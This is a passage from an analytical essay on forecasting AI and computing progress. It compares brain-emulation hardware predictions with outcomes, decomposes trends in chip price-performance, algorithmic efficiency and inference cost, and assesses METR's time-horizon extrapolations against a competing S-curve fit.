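| Nordhaus, S-curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% | 51% |

The medians exclude runs in which hardware never became good enough, so comparing them is misleading. William Nordhaus's computing data give an earlier median than Koh and Magee's but a more pessimistic forecast. When every run is counted, the chance of an emulation is about 25% by 2059 with Nordhaus's data and about 40% by 2064 with Koh and Magee's.

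Sandberg also tried a pure exponential, which gave a later median date, 2115, even though it has no ceiling. A single exponential fitted to more than a century of data averages slow early progress with fast recent progress, while an S-curve can follow the recent speed-up before it levels off. As usual with S-curves, the ceiling is very uncertain, and the 90% interval for computing per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude.

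The order in which the requirements for brain emulation are met affects how much warning people would have. If the hardware requirement is met last, researchers will probably emulate small animals first, and everyone can watch them progress to larger brains. If the neuroscience requirement is met last, computing will already be cheap, and one breakthrough could let people run huge numbers of emulations almost at once.

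Sandberg warned that the results mostly combine his own guesses. The 8% for scanning, for instance, depends on his assumption that it would take about a decade once serious work began. The model still improves on a single hardware date, because readers can change any guess they disagree with and see how much the result moves.

### Hardware in 2019 and since

In 2019 the cheapest graphics cards cost $0.03 per billion operations per second, according to AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). At that price, the roadmap's 10¹⁸ operations per second cost about $30 million, which is 30 times the stated budget but well within the $100 million that the forecast actually assumed. This counts only the cards and assumes they run at their theoretical peak. The corrected requirement of 10¹⁹ operations per second would have cost $300 million in 2019, and would cost about $115 million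 at the 2025 AMD card's launch price.

The hardware forecast was roughly right because two errors offset each other. It started from a price that was far too high and assumed a decline that was far too steep. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in a footnote that consumer graphics processors might already cost only about $0.20 per billion operations per second, some 500 times less than Roadrunner. That price then fell about sevenfold by 2019, while their supercomputer trend implied a fall of more than 900-fold.

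Supercomputers fell behind the roadmap's fast trend. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed of El Capitan, a machine completed in 2024, at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and the typical cost of such systems at $600 million. That is about 280 times as much computing per dollar as Roadrunner offered, a tenfold gain every 6.5 years. This rate almost exactly matches the roadmap's more cautious trend, which was based on ordinary computers. The fast trend was based on a constant price for top machines, but that price rose about sixfold.

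Comparisons like these also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. El Capitan's rating is for high-precision numbers, but graphics cards perform the most operations per dollar on lower-precision ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) objects that some headline growth rates mix number formats from 16 bits down to 4, even though the shorter formats are less versatile.

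The cheaper levels of detail do not help much with the more expensive ones. Emulating electrophysiology at 10²² operations per second would cost about $115 billion in 2025 graphics cards. At the rate Epoch AI measured, $100 million would buy that much computing power around 2050 instead of 2033. Emulation may need much less, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a model with five compartments per neuron would fit on a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which has a theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. They stress that such a model leaves out long-term learning and much else that may be essential.

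Memory turned out to be a bigger problem than processing speed, contrary to the roadmap's dates. El Capitan has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, less than the 8,000 terabytes that $1 million was supposed to buy in 2019. It has 42,400 times the processing speed of a leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004, but only 540 times the memory. The links between chips have improved even more slowly than memory, and a brain model has to pass signals between chips constantly. Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed that memory access was speeding up far more slowly than capacity was growing, but they based their dates only on capacity and processing speed.

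In the largest brain simulation so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran 120 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the processors had to wait for messages from one another.

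### Enough hardware without a working emulation

The Fudan simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but it was not an emulation of anyone's brain. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real one has.

The worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, provides a better test of the method. Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. A forecaster who assumed that emulation required only hardware and a wiring diagram would have dated the worm's emulation to the 1980s. Forty years later, models reproduce some of its behaviours, such as crawling, but nobody has a complete emulation.

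Researchers still lack data on how each neuron responds and how strongly each connection acts, which a wiring diagram does not show. To get it, they have to record neurons in a living animal, and the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes. Models of the fruit fly have the same gap. A group at Berkeley used the fly's full wiring diagram to model about 140,000 neurons. The model reproduced feeding and grooming, but with most of the virtual brain silenced. As with cheap sequencing and medicine, a cheaper input helps little while another step limits progress.

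The roadmap's figures also imply dates for emulating a mouse brain. A mouse brain has about 0.1% as many connections as a human brain, so the hardware should be ready 11 years earlier, in 2008 for a spiking network and 2022 for electrophysiology. But no one has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The largest piece that Zanichelli and colleagues report is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and people have fully checked only about 2% of its neurons for tracing errors.

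Scanning is improving quickly, however. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a map of a whole mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the complete map could be made for $100 million in about five years. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that cuts the human checking about 80-fold. Another is a method of swelling brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its connections. Mapping the first human brain would still cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

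Recording is harder to scale up. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only in about the top millimetre of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record a whole mouse brain at the necessary speed. They hope instead to learn, in small animals, how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, then apply those rules to larger brains. Nobody knows how well this will work, and cheaper processors will not resolve that uncertainty.

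Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He allows that it could take another 20 to 50 years and cost ten times as much. He also expects the first emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, which would fall short of the roadmap's goal of emulating a particular person.

### Earliest dates and other routes

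The absence of an emulation in 2019 does not refute the roadmap, because Sandberg and Bostrom presented each figure as an "earliest possible date" for a given budget and level of detail, assuming that Moore's law continued. They also discussed scanning and interpretation at length. They concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological detail is enough, and Schons's optimistic date is compatible with that.

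An earliest date is a poor guide to the actual date, however, unless the requirement it is based on is likely to be met last. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this was likely for hardware, and named computing power and funding for large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold emulation back. The worm was already evidence against this in 2008, since researchers had had its wiring diagram and enough computing power for two decades and still had not emulated it.

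Brain emulation could also arrive earlier than these dates. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a program that updates a connection only when a signal arrives, instead of thousands of times a second, can cut the computing by a factor of a hundred or more. On the roadmap's fast trend, a hundredfold saving brings the date forward by more than seven years.

Capable AI arrived without emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues list chess, Go, software development and parts of mathematics among the tasks on which AI has approached, matched or surpassed people. Language models process information quite differently from brains, and Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles. Sandberg and Bostrom had recognised that AI might overtake emulation, but they considered emulation easier to forecast because it had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear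 measure of how far away success was. That was a fair point about measurement, but capable AI still arrived before emulation.

Moravec's forecast holds up better because he used the brain only to estimate the computing power that intelligence requires. He expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from big sets of examples, and their makers to copy the results into many cheaper machines. Companies now build AI in a similar way, although the most capable models run in data centres rather than on $1,000 computers.

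His success is weak evidence that the brain needs 100 million MIPS. At a doubling time of 18 months, an estimate ten times higher or lower would have moved his date by only five years, and his forecast would still have been about right.

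## The falling price of AI hardware and of a fixed level of AI performance

The brain emulation forecasts assumed that the software would always need the same number of operations, so only cheaper hardware could bring the date closer. Developers of language models, by contrast, keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Forecasters therefore follow three metrics:

- the operations per second that a dollar buys in AI chips
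- the computation needed to train a model that reaches a fixed score on a test
- the price of running the cheapest model that reaches that score, often quoted per token (a word or piece of a word)

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen severalfold each year, while the amount of computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has taken 1.7 years to double. Using one rate in place of the other can put a forecast off by orders of magnitude within a few years.

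### Operations per second per dollar

The average performance per dollar of AI chips sold has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combined quarterly sales estimates for 24 kinds of chip with estimates of what buyers paid, then divided total performance sold by total spending in 2025 dollars. To make number formats comparable, it multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as higher performance.

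The fitted growth rate of 49% a year has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025 it rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year, which is slower than the fitted rate. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year.

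Epoch AI's earlier estimate was lower, at a tenfold gain in 8.2 years, or 32% a year. The improvement was only 17% a year from the cheapest graphics cards that AI Impacts found in 2019 to the AMD card of 2025. The estimates differ partly because 32-bit ratings, like those in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), leave out the faster lower-precision arithmetic.

Epoch AI's interval describes the past growth rate, and a forecast needs a much wider one. Over five years, growth of 36% to 66% a year would multiply computing per dollar by 4.7 to 12.6. Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and noise implies a noise level, K, of about 0.32 for a technology improving this fast. With nine years of data and correlated shocks, the central forecast is a factor of 7 and the 95% prediction interval runs from 0.7 to about 70, so a dollar might buy no more computing in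 2030 than in 2025.

Profit margins also affect the metric. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at their selling price, which includes a high margin. If Nvidia cut its prices by a third, its chips' performance per dollar would rise by half, which is as much as the trend rises in a year, even though the chips hadn't changed.

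### The memory-chip price surge of 2026

AI servers also need a lot of memory, which has become much more expensive. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports estimates from the market researcher TrendForce that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025 and would rise another 55% to 60% in the next. Together, these increases would more than double prices in six months. Manufacturers had moved production to memory for AI servers, leaving too little for other uses.

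DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price had therefore risen about 4.5-fold. Some of that may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory, but the rise is still far larger than past price changes would suggest. It is a change of +1.5 in log price, about five standard deviations from the yearly change expected on Farmer and Lafond's figures for DRAM, so under a model with normally distributed shocks such a rise has almost no chance of happening.

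Forecasters expect DRAM prices to keep rising, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts that add up to a rise of 8% to 31% during 2027. Shortages may still get worse. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters.

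The 49% figure doesn't include the surge in memory prices, because Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and covers the price of the chip or module, not the whole server. If memory made up 15% of a server's cost before the surge and its price is now 4.5 times as high, the server costs 0.85 + 0.15 × 4.5 = 1.53 times as much, which cancels about a year of progress in chips.

### The computation needed to reach a fixed score

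Better algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data and model designs, reduce the computation needed for a given result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho and co-workers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed had halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3).

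Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold fall each year. Most tests soon become too easy to distinguish the best models, so the researchers combined scores from 38 tests into one capability scale for 179 models. They then needed to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation. For this they used families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. On average, capability rose by k = 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation. Among the most capable models, capability at a fixed amount of computation rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is therefore

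exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated savings depend heavily on k, which is in the denominator of an exponent and comes from only 12 models. The savings are fourfold a year for one family, fivefold for another and 20-fold for the third. The full range is 1- to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3- to 60-fold.

The saving may also depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without major innovations of the past decade. Most innovations reduced computation by less than half. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind today's language models. Its advantage grew with scale, from 8-fold for a modest level of performance to 29-fold for a better one. Extrapolating to the large models of 2023,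 the researchers attributed 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this switch and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger gains at larger scales.

The largest model tested had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so this is a long extrapolation. If it holds, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress came from running a few good ideas on more and more hardware, and someone with a fixed amount of hardware would have gained much less from them.

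Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, also attribute most progress at the frontier to computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in their sample, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of 7.5. Algorithms have contributed more below the frontier, where the computation needed to reach modest scores fell by up to 8,000-fold.

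### The price of a fixed score

Most users care about what it costs to run a model, not to train it. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token at which any model matched a given score on six tests, and fitted an exponential trend to each series. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The data run to early 2025.

One price series starts with GPT-4, which in March 2023 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored higher at 12 cents per million. The line fitted to the series falls 40-fold a year, but the first and last prices imply a 27-fold annual drop. Almost all of the fall had happened by May 2024, when a Google model that met the 33% threshold cost 13 cents. That threshold is also low, since guessing among four options gives 25%.

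The 21 series share only 36 distinct prices, so they provide much less independent evidence than 21 separate series would. In nine of the series, the final price is Phi 4's. If its developers had tuned it to these kinds of tests, or its training data had included some of the questions, those nine slopes would be too steep. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and says that such tuning seems to have become more common since 2024, when the fastest price falls also began.

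Price per token can mislead in either direction. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low. Epoch AI left these models out for this reason. The cost of an answer can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model from April 2025 wrote 43 million tokens, and the one from December 2025 wrote only 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold, so the price per token had roughly tripled.

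*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of completing a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Its data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include reasoning models. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Test | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval |
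|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

These rates are far below Epoch AI's median of 50-fold, and in a later post Epoch AI estimates the trend at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The later estimate is better for forecasting because it counts the tokens used and draws on many more models per test. For software problems, however, the 13 data points do not rule out unchanged costs.

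The measured rate of price decline depends as much on the choice of score as on the choice of test. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. A forecaster who applies the rate for a recently achieved score over a decade assumes that the early price falls will not slow down, but the lowest band suggests that they do.

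In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted models by market tier instead of score. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, so they fell by less than half each year. Models in each tier also improved, which the price per token does not reflect.

Gundlach and Lynch's team also estimated why costs had fallen. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. If prices fell more across all models than among open-weight ones, the researchers attributed the difference to shrinking profit margins. They then divided the price drop for open-weight models by the improvement in chips and attributed the rest to better algorithms.

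| Source of the yearly fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| Better chips | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Better algorithms | 3.22 | 3.28 |
| Product | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Gundlach and colleagues made a small error in their figure for chips. Their source found that performance per dollar improves about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, but they treated this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Using 1.3 raises the factor attributed to algorithms for science questions to 3.5, and using Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49 lowers it to 3.1, so the paper's rounded estimate of threefold still holds.

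The competition factor is much less certain. It is 1.15 on one test and 2.49 on the other, although the margin on a token does not depend on which test the buyer runs. Subsidies are even harder to detect. A company that sells tokens at a loss to attract customers lowers the price without lowering the cost, and companies that host open-weight models can do this too. Competition and subsidies can't keep lowering prices indefinitely, because once margins are gone, sellers can only cut prices as fast as their costs fall.

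### Why the rates multiply

The computation behind a new model depends on how much its developer spends, how much computing each dollar buys, and how well the algorithms use it. Multiplying the three gives effective compute, the amount of computation that the old algorithms would need for the same result:

E = S·H·A

Here S is spending in dollars, H is operations per dollar and A is algorithmic efficiency. If all three double, E rises eightfold. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

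ln E = ln S + ln H + ln A

The drifts therefore add, and each one's share of the total is its share of the growth.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold improvement in chips gives 5.2-fold growth in computation, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI reports directly. A factor of 3 for algorithms is near the middle of the 2 to 6 range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

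| Input | Growth per year | Drift | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 46% |
| Chips | 1.49-fold | 0.40 | 14% |
| Algorithms | 3-fold | 1.10 | 40% |
| Effective compute | 15.6-fold | 2.75 | 100% |

With Ho and Denain's sixfold estimate for algorithms, the total would be 31-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses slower growth in spending and gets about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute the least in all these versions, although the older forecasts from computing per dollar were based entirely on them.

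Multiplying the factors is exact only if each is measured with the others at their actual values. Gundlach and Fogelson's team found that several improvements gave a 7.9-fold saving when combined, although multiplying their separate savings predicted 21.7-fold. If algorithms save more at larger scales, slower growth in spending would also reduce the algorithmic factor.

### How long each input can keep growing

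Spending is closest to its limit. The cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year, or 150-fold in four years. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) expects total capital spending by the largest cloud companies to rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, which is a threefold increase in two years. Training costs would rise twelvefold over the same period if their trend continued, so training's share of that spending would have to quadruple. Memory's share would also rise, from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. That would leave about 9% less for everything else in 2027 than in 2026, despite the larger total.

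The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computation in the largest training runs is growing 5-fold. A run that used 3% of a year's new computing power would need nearly all of it five years later. Epoch AI says the trends appear set to continue through 2030. They could continue for a few more years if developers devote more of their hardware to training or train for longer, but they are a poor basis for a forecast beyond then. If spending growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and the other factors kept growing at their current rates, effective compute would grow 6.7-fold a year instead of 15.6-fold.

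Chips have the longest record, so their trend is the safest to extend for about five years, within the wide interval given earlier. Algorithmic progress has no obvious nearby physical limit, but it has depended on rapid hiring, and no laboratory can more than double its staff every year for long. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that research labour at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of research effort has raised efficiency about 2.1-fold, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 5.7.

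AI systems could supply the extra research labour. Tadepalli simulated this with no added hardware or people, and progress accelerated in 49% of the draws. He cautions against reading this figure as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the variance in the outcome. A forecast of algorithmic progress for more than a few years therefore has to cover both a slowdown and an acceleration.

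### Cheaper abilities and new ones

The price of reaching a fixed score shows how quickly an existing ability becomes affordable, but not when a new ability will appear, because the price series begins only once a model has reached the score. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-3's 44% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $2 on 6 March 2023. Eight days later, GPT-4 raised the top score in the data from 68% to 86%, a jump whose timing a forecaster could not have predicted from the falling price.

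Tadepalli's model similarly separates efficiency (output per unit of computing on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of tasks AI can do). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually become the bottleneck.

Supporters of price trends can reply that cheap computation itself raises ability, because a model can make more attempts or reason for longer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

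1 − (1 − p)^N

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 63%. Repeated attempts work well when a computer can check the answers, as with a program that must pass tests. They work less well when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, or when the model makes the same mistake every time.

There is good evidence that longer reasoning improves performance. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the benefit from a chart OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI reports that, in Ord's reading, a hundred times more computation per question raised the score on competition mathematics from about 20% to about 80%. Better chips alone would take over 11 years to provide that much extra computation at the same price. If costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year, it would take only two to three years, though part of that fall comes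 from switching to newer models, which may benefit less from extra reasoning.

Spending more on each answer also helps explain recent progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond fixed, the yearly improvement among the most cost-effective models fell by about half. The effect was smaller for mathematics and software. It disappeared among the seven models that set record scores on GPQA Diamond, though seven is too few to settle the question.

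A falling price can produce new abilities, but the size of the effect depends on the task. Epoch AI notes that further training has let models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of reasoning. A forecaster cannot identify such tasks from a price trend alone.

New abilities also tend to be expensive at first. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the model with the best score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching each earlier score fell. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in late 2024. If that cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the same performance would cost $3 per task after three to four years.

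## METR's time horizon: extrapolating a measured ability

A forecaster can measure what AI does now and extend that record, instead of inferring future ability from the price of chips or tokens. Ordinary tests give only short records because they soon become too easy for new models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that when a harder test replaces an old one, the new scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. No single test had questions easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025.

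METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses the time people need for a task as a common scale for measuring AI ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Unlike a percentage score, a horizon has no maximum, so it can grow exponentially for as long as METR can find longer tasks.

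METR's time horizon measures ability, so a forecaster who extrapolates it does not have to show that a cheaper product will bring new ability. The forecaster still has to assume that the trend will continue and that METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, represent other work.

### How METR estimates a horizon

The first version used 170 tasks. The shortest were single steps in software work that take a person one to 30 seconds, and 14 of the tasks take eight hours or more. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each model attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

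METR turns these results into a horizon by logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The regression finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the matching formula for the longest task a model completes with any other probability p:

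t = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1. It has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its chance reaches 99% only on tasks of about 73 seconds or less. If β is 0.6 instead, the 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to 12. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they are.

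The two hours are the time a person would need for the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

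### Seven months, and then faster

METR's researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. In March 2025 they reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour. They predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 7.5 doublings from one hour and would take 52 months to reach at that rate.

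The line accounted for 98% of the variance, as did the line through Ivan Smith's disk prices, but the close fit was equally weak evidence that the slope was constant. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, reports that the doubling time depends on when the data start.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
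|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The first row for 228 tasks uses the old estimates for models before 2023.) Progress had sped up, but part of the change came from the new set of tasks. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper even though the models were the same.

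In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. They reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, longer tasks. Extending the original trend, a doubling every seven months, from one hour in March 2025 gives about seven hours for November 2026, which is too low by a factor of nearly four.

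In January 2026, a forecaster could have started from Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes. A year's growth from there gives 19 hours at the slope since 2019, 37 hours at the slope since 2023, and 93 hours at the slope since 2024. The measured horizon was 27 hours, between the first two forecasts. The slope from the shortest window gave the worst forecast, more than three times the measured value. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks again between the two measurements.

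Informed people also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher found that software forecasts made on 14 January for the whole of 2026 were already much too conservative by February. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated growth of about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Growth had not slowed by November.

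### An S-curve through the same points

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that a levelling-off fitted METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They took 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. The curve's inflection, when the horizon grows fastest in minutes per day, was on 6 June 2025, so on this reading the slowdown had already begun. The mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Because METR's data are in minutes, these correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

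A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The models released on either side of the inflection point, o3 and Grok 4, had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve must level off at around 200 minutes.

The errors look so different mainly because squaring errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to the last few models. The last model had a horizon of 173 minutes, so a forecast 20% too high is off by 35 minutes and adds about 1,200 to the sum of squares. A forecast of twice GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon adds only 29. If the errors are measured in logarithms before squaring, the twofold error counts 14 times as much as the 20% error.

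A curve fitted to minutes can be far off for the early models. For example, a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection on 6 June 2025, and that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds. That is about a fiftieth of the measured value, but the difference is only about five minutes, so it hardly affects the fit on the scale that Ge and colleagues used.

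Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are proportional. METR's 95% interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for the last model, and both extend roughly a factor of two either side of the estimate. A curve that passes within five minutes of points this uncertain is fitting noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of errors is unfair, since METR fitted its line by minimising errors in logarithms and they fitted theirs by minimising errors in minutes. Their curve also has an extra parameter, and they scored both curves on the data used to fit them.

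Newer models soon passed the ceiling. METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, before the paper's date of 9 February, but the interval started at 110 minutes and so included the ceiling. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts that model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, all above 200 minutes. By November the longest horizon was eight times the ceiling.

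Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The later models do not refute their point about fragility, and METR's first forecast was off by a factor of nearly four within 20 months. But they also argued that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and the later models are strong evidence against that claim.

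METR rejects logistic fits because, as Sandberg and colleagues showed, early data barely constrain an S-curve's ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't rule out a nearby ceiling.

### S-curves that multiply

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

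h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here b is the ability of the underlying language model, r is the extra ability from training it to reason step by step, and γ₁ and γ₂ are scaling constants. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, and r applies only to reasoning models. In the fitted model, b reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and r was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

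The product of several S-curves can rise almost exponentially for a long time. Spending, chips and algorithms multiply in this way. If three components each improve 50% a year, their product grows 3.4-fold a year (1.5³). It grows 2.25-fold a year after one levels off and 1.5-fold after a second does. The paper proves a general version for any number of evenly spaced S-curves, in which growth slows as each component levels off and stops after the last inflection.

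The percentage growth rate of a product of logistic curves can only fall, because each curve's growth rate falls from the start, but the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose around 2024. The fitted formula allows for this because it adds the reasoning term to 1, so the term has almost no effect while it is small and raises the growth rate as it becomes large.

The forecast was too low. It stayed close to METR's original trend until early July 2026, when that trend gives about five hours, and then levelled off. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so if the underlying model's ability was nearly level by then, the forecast horizon could not have risen much above ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed ten hours in February.

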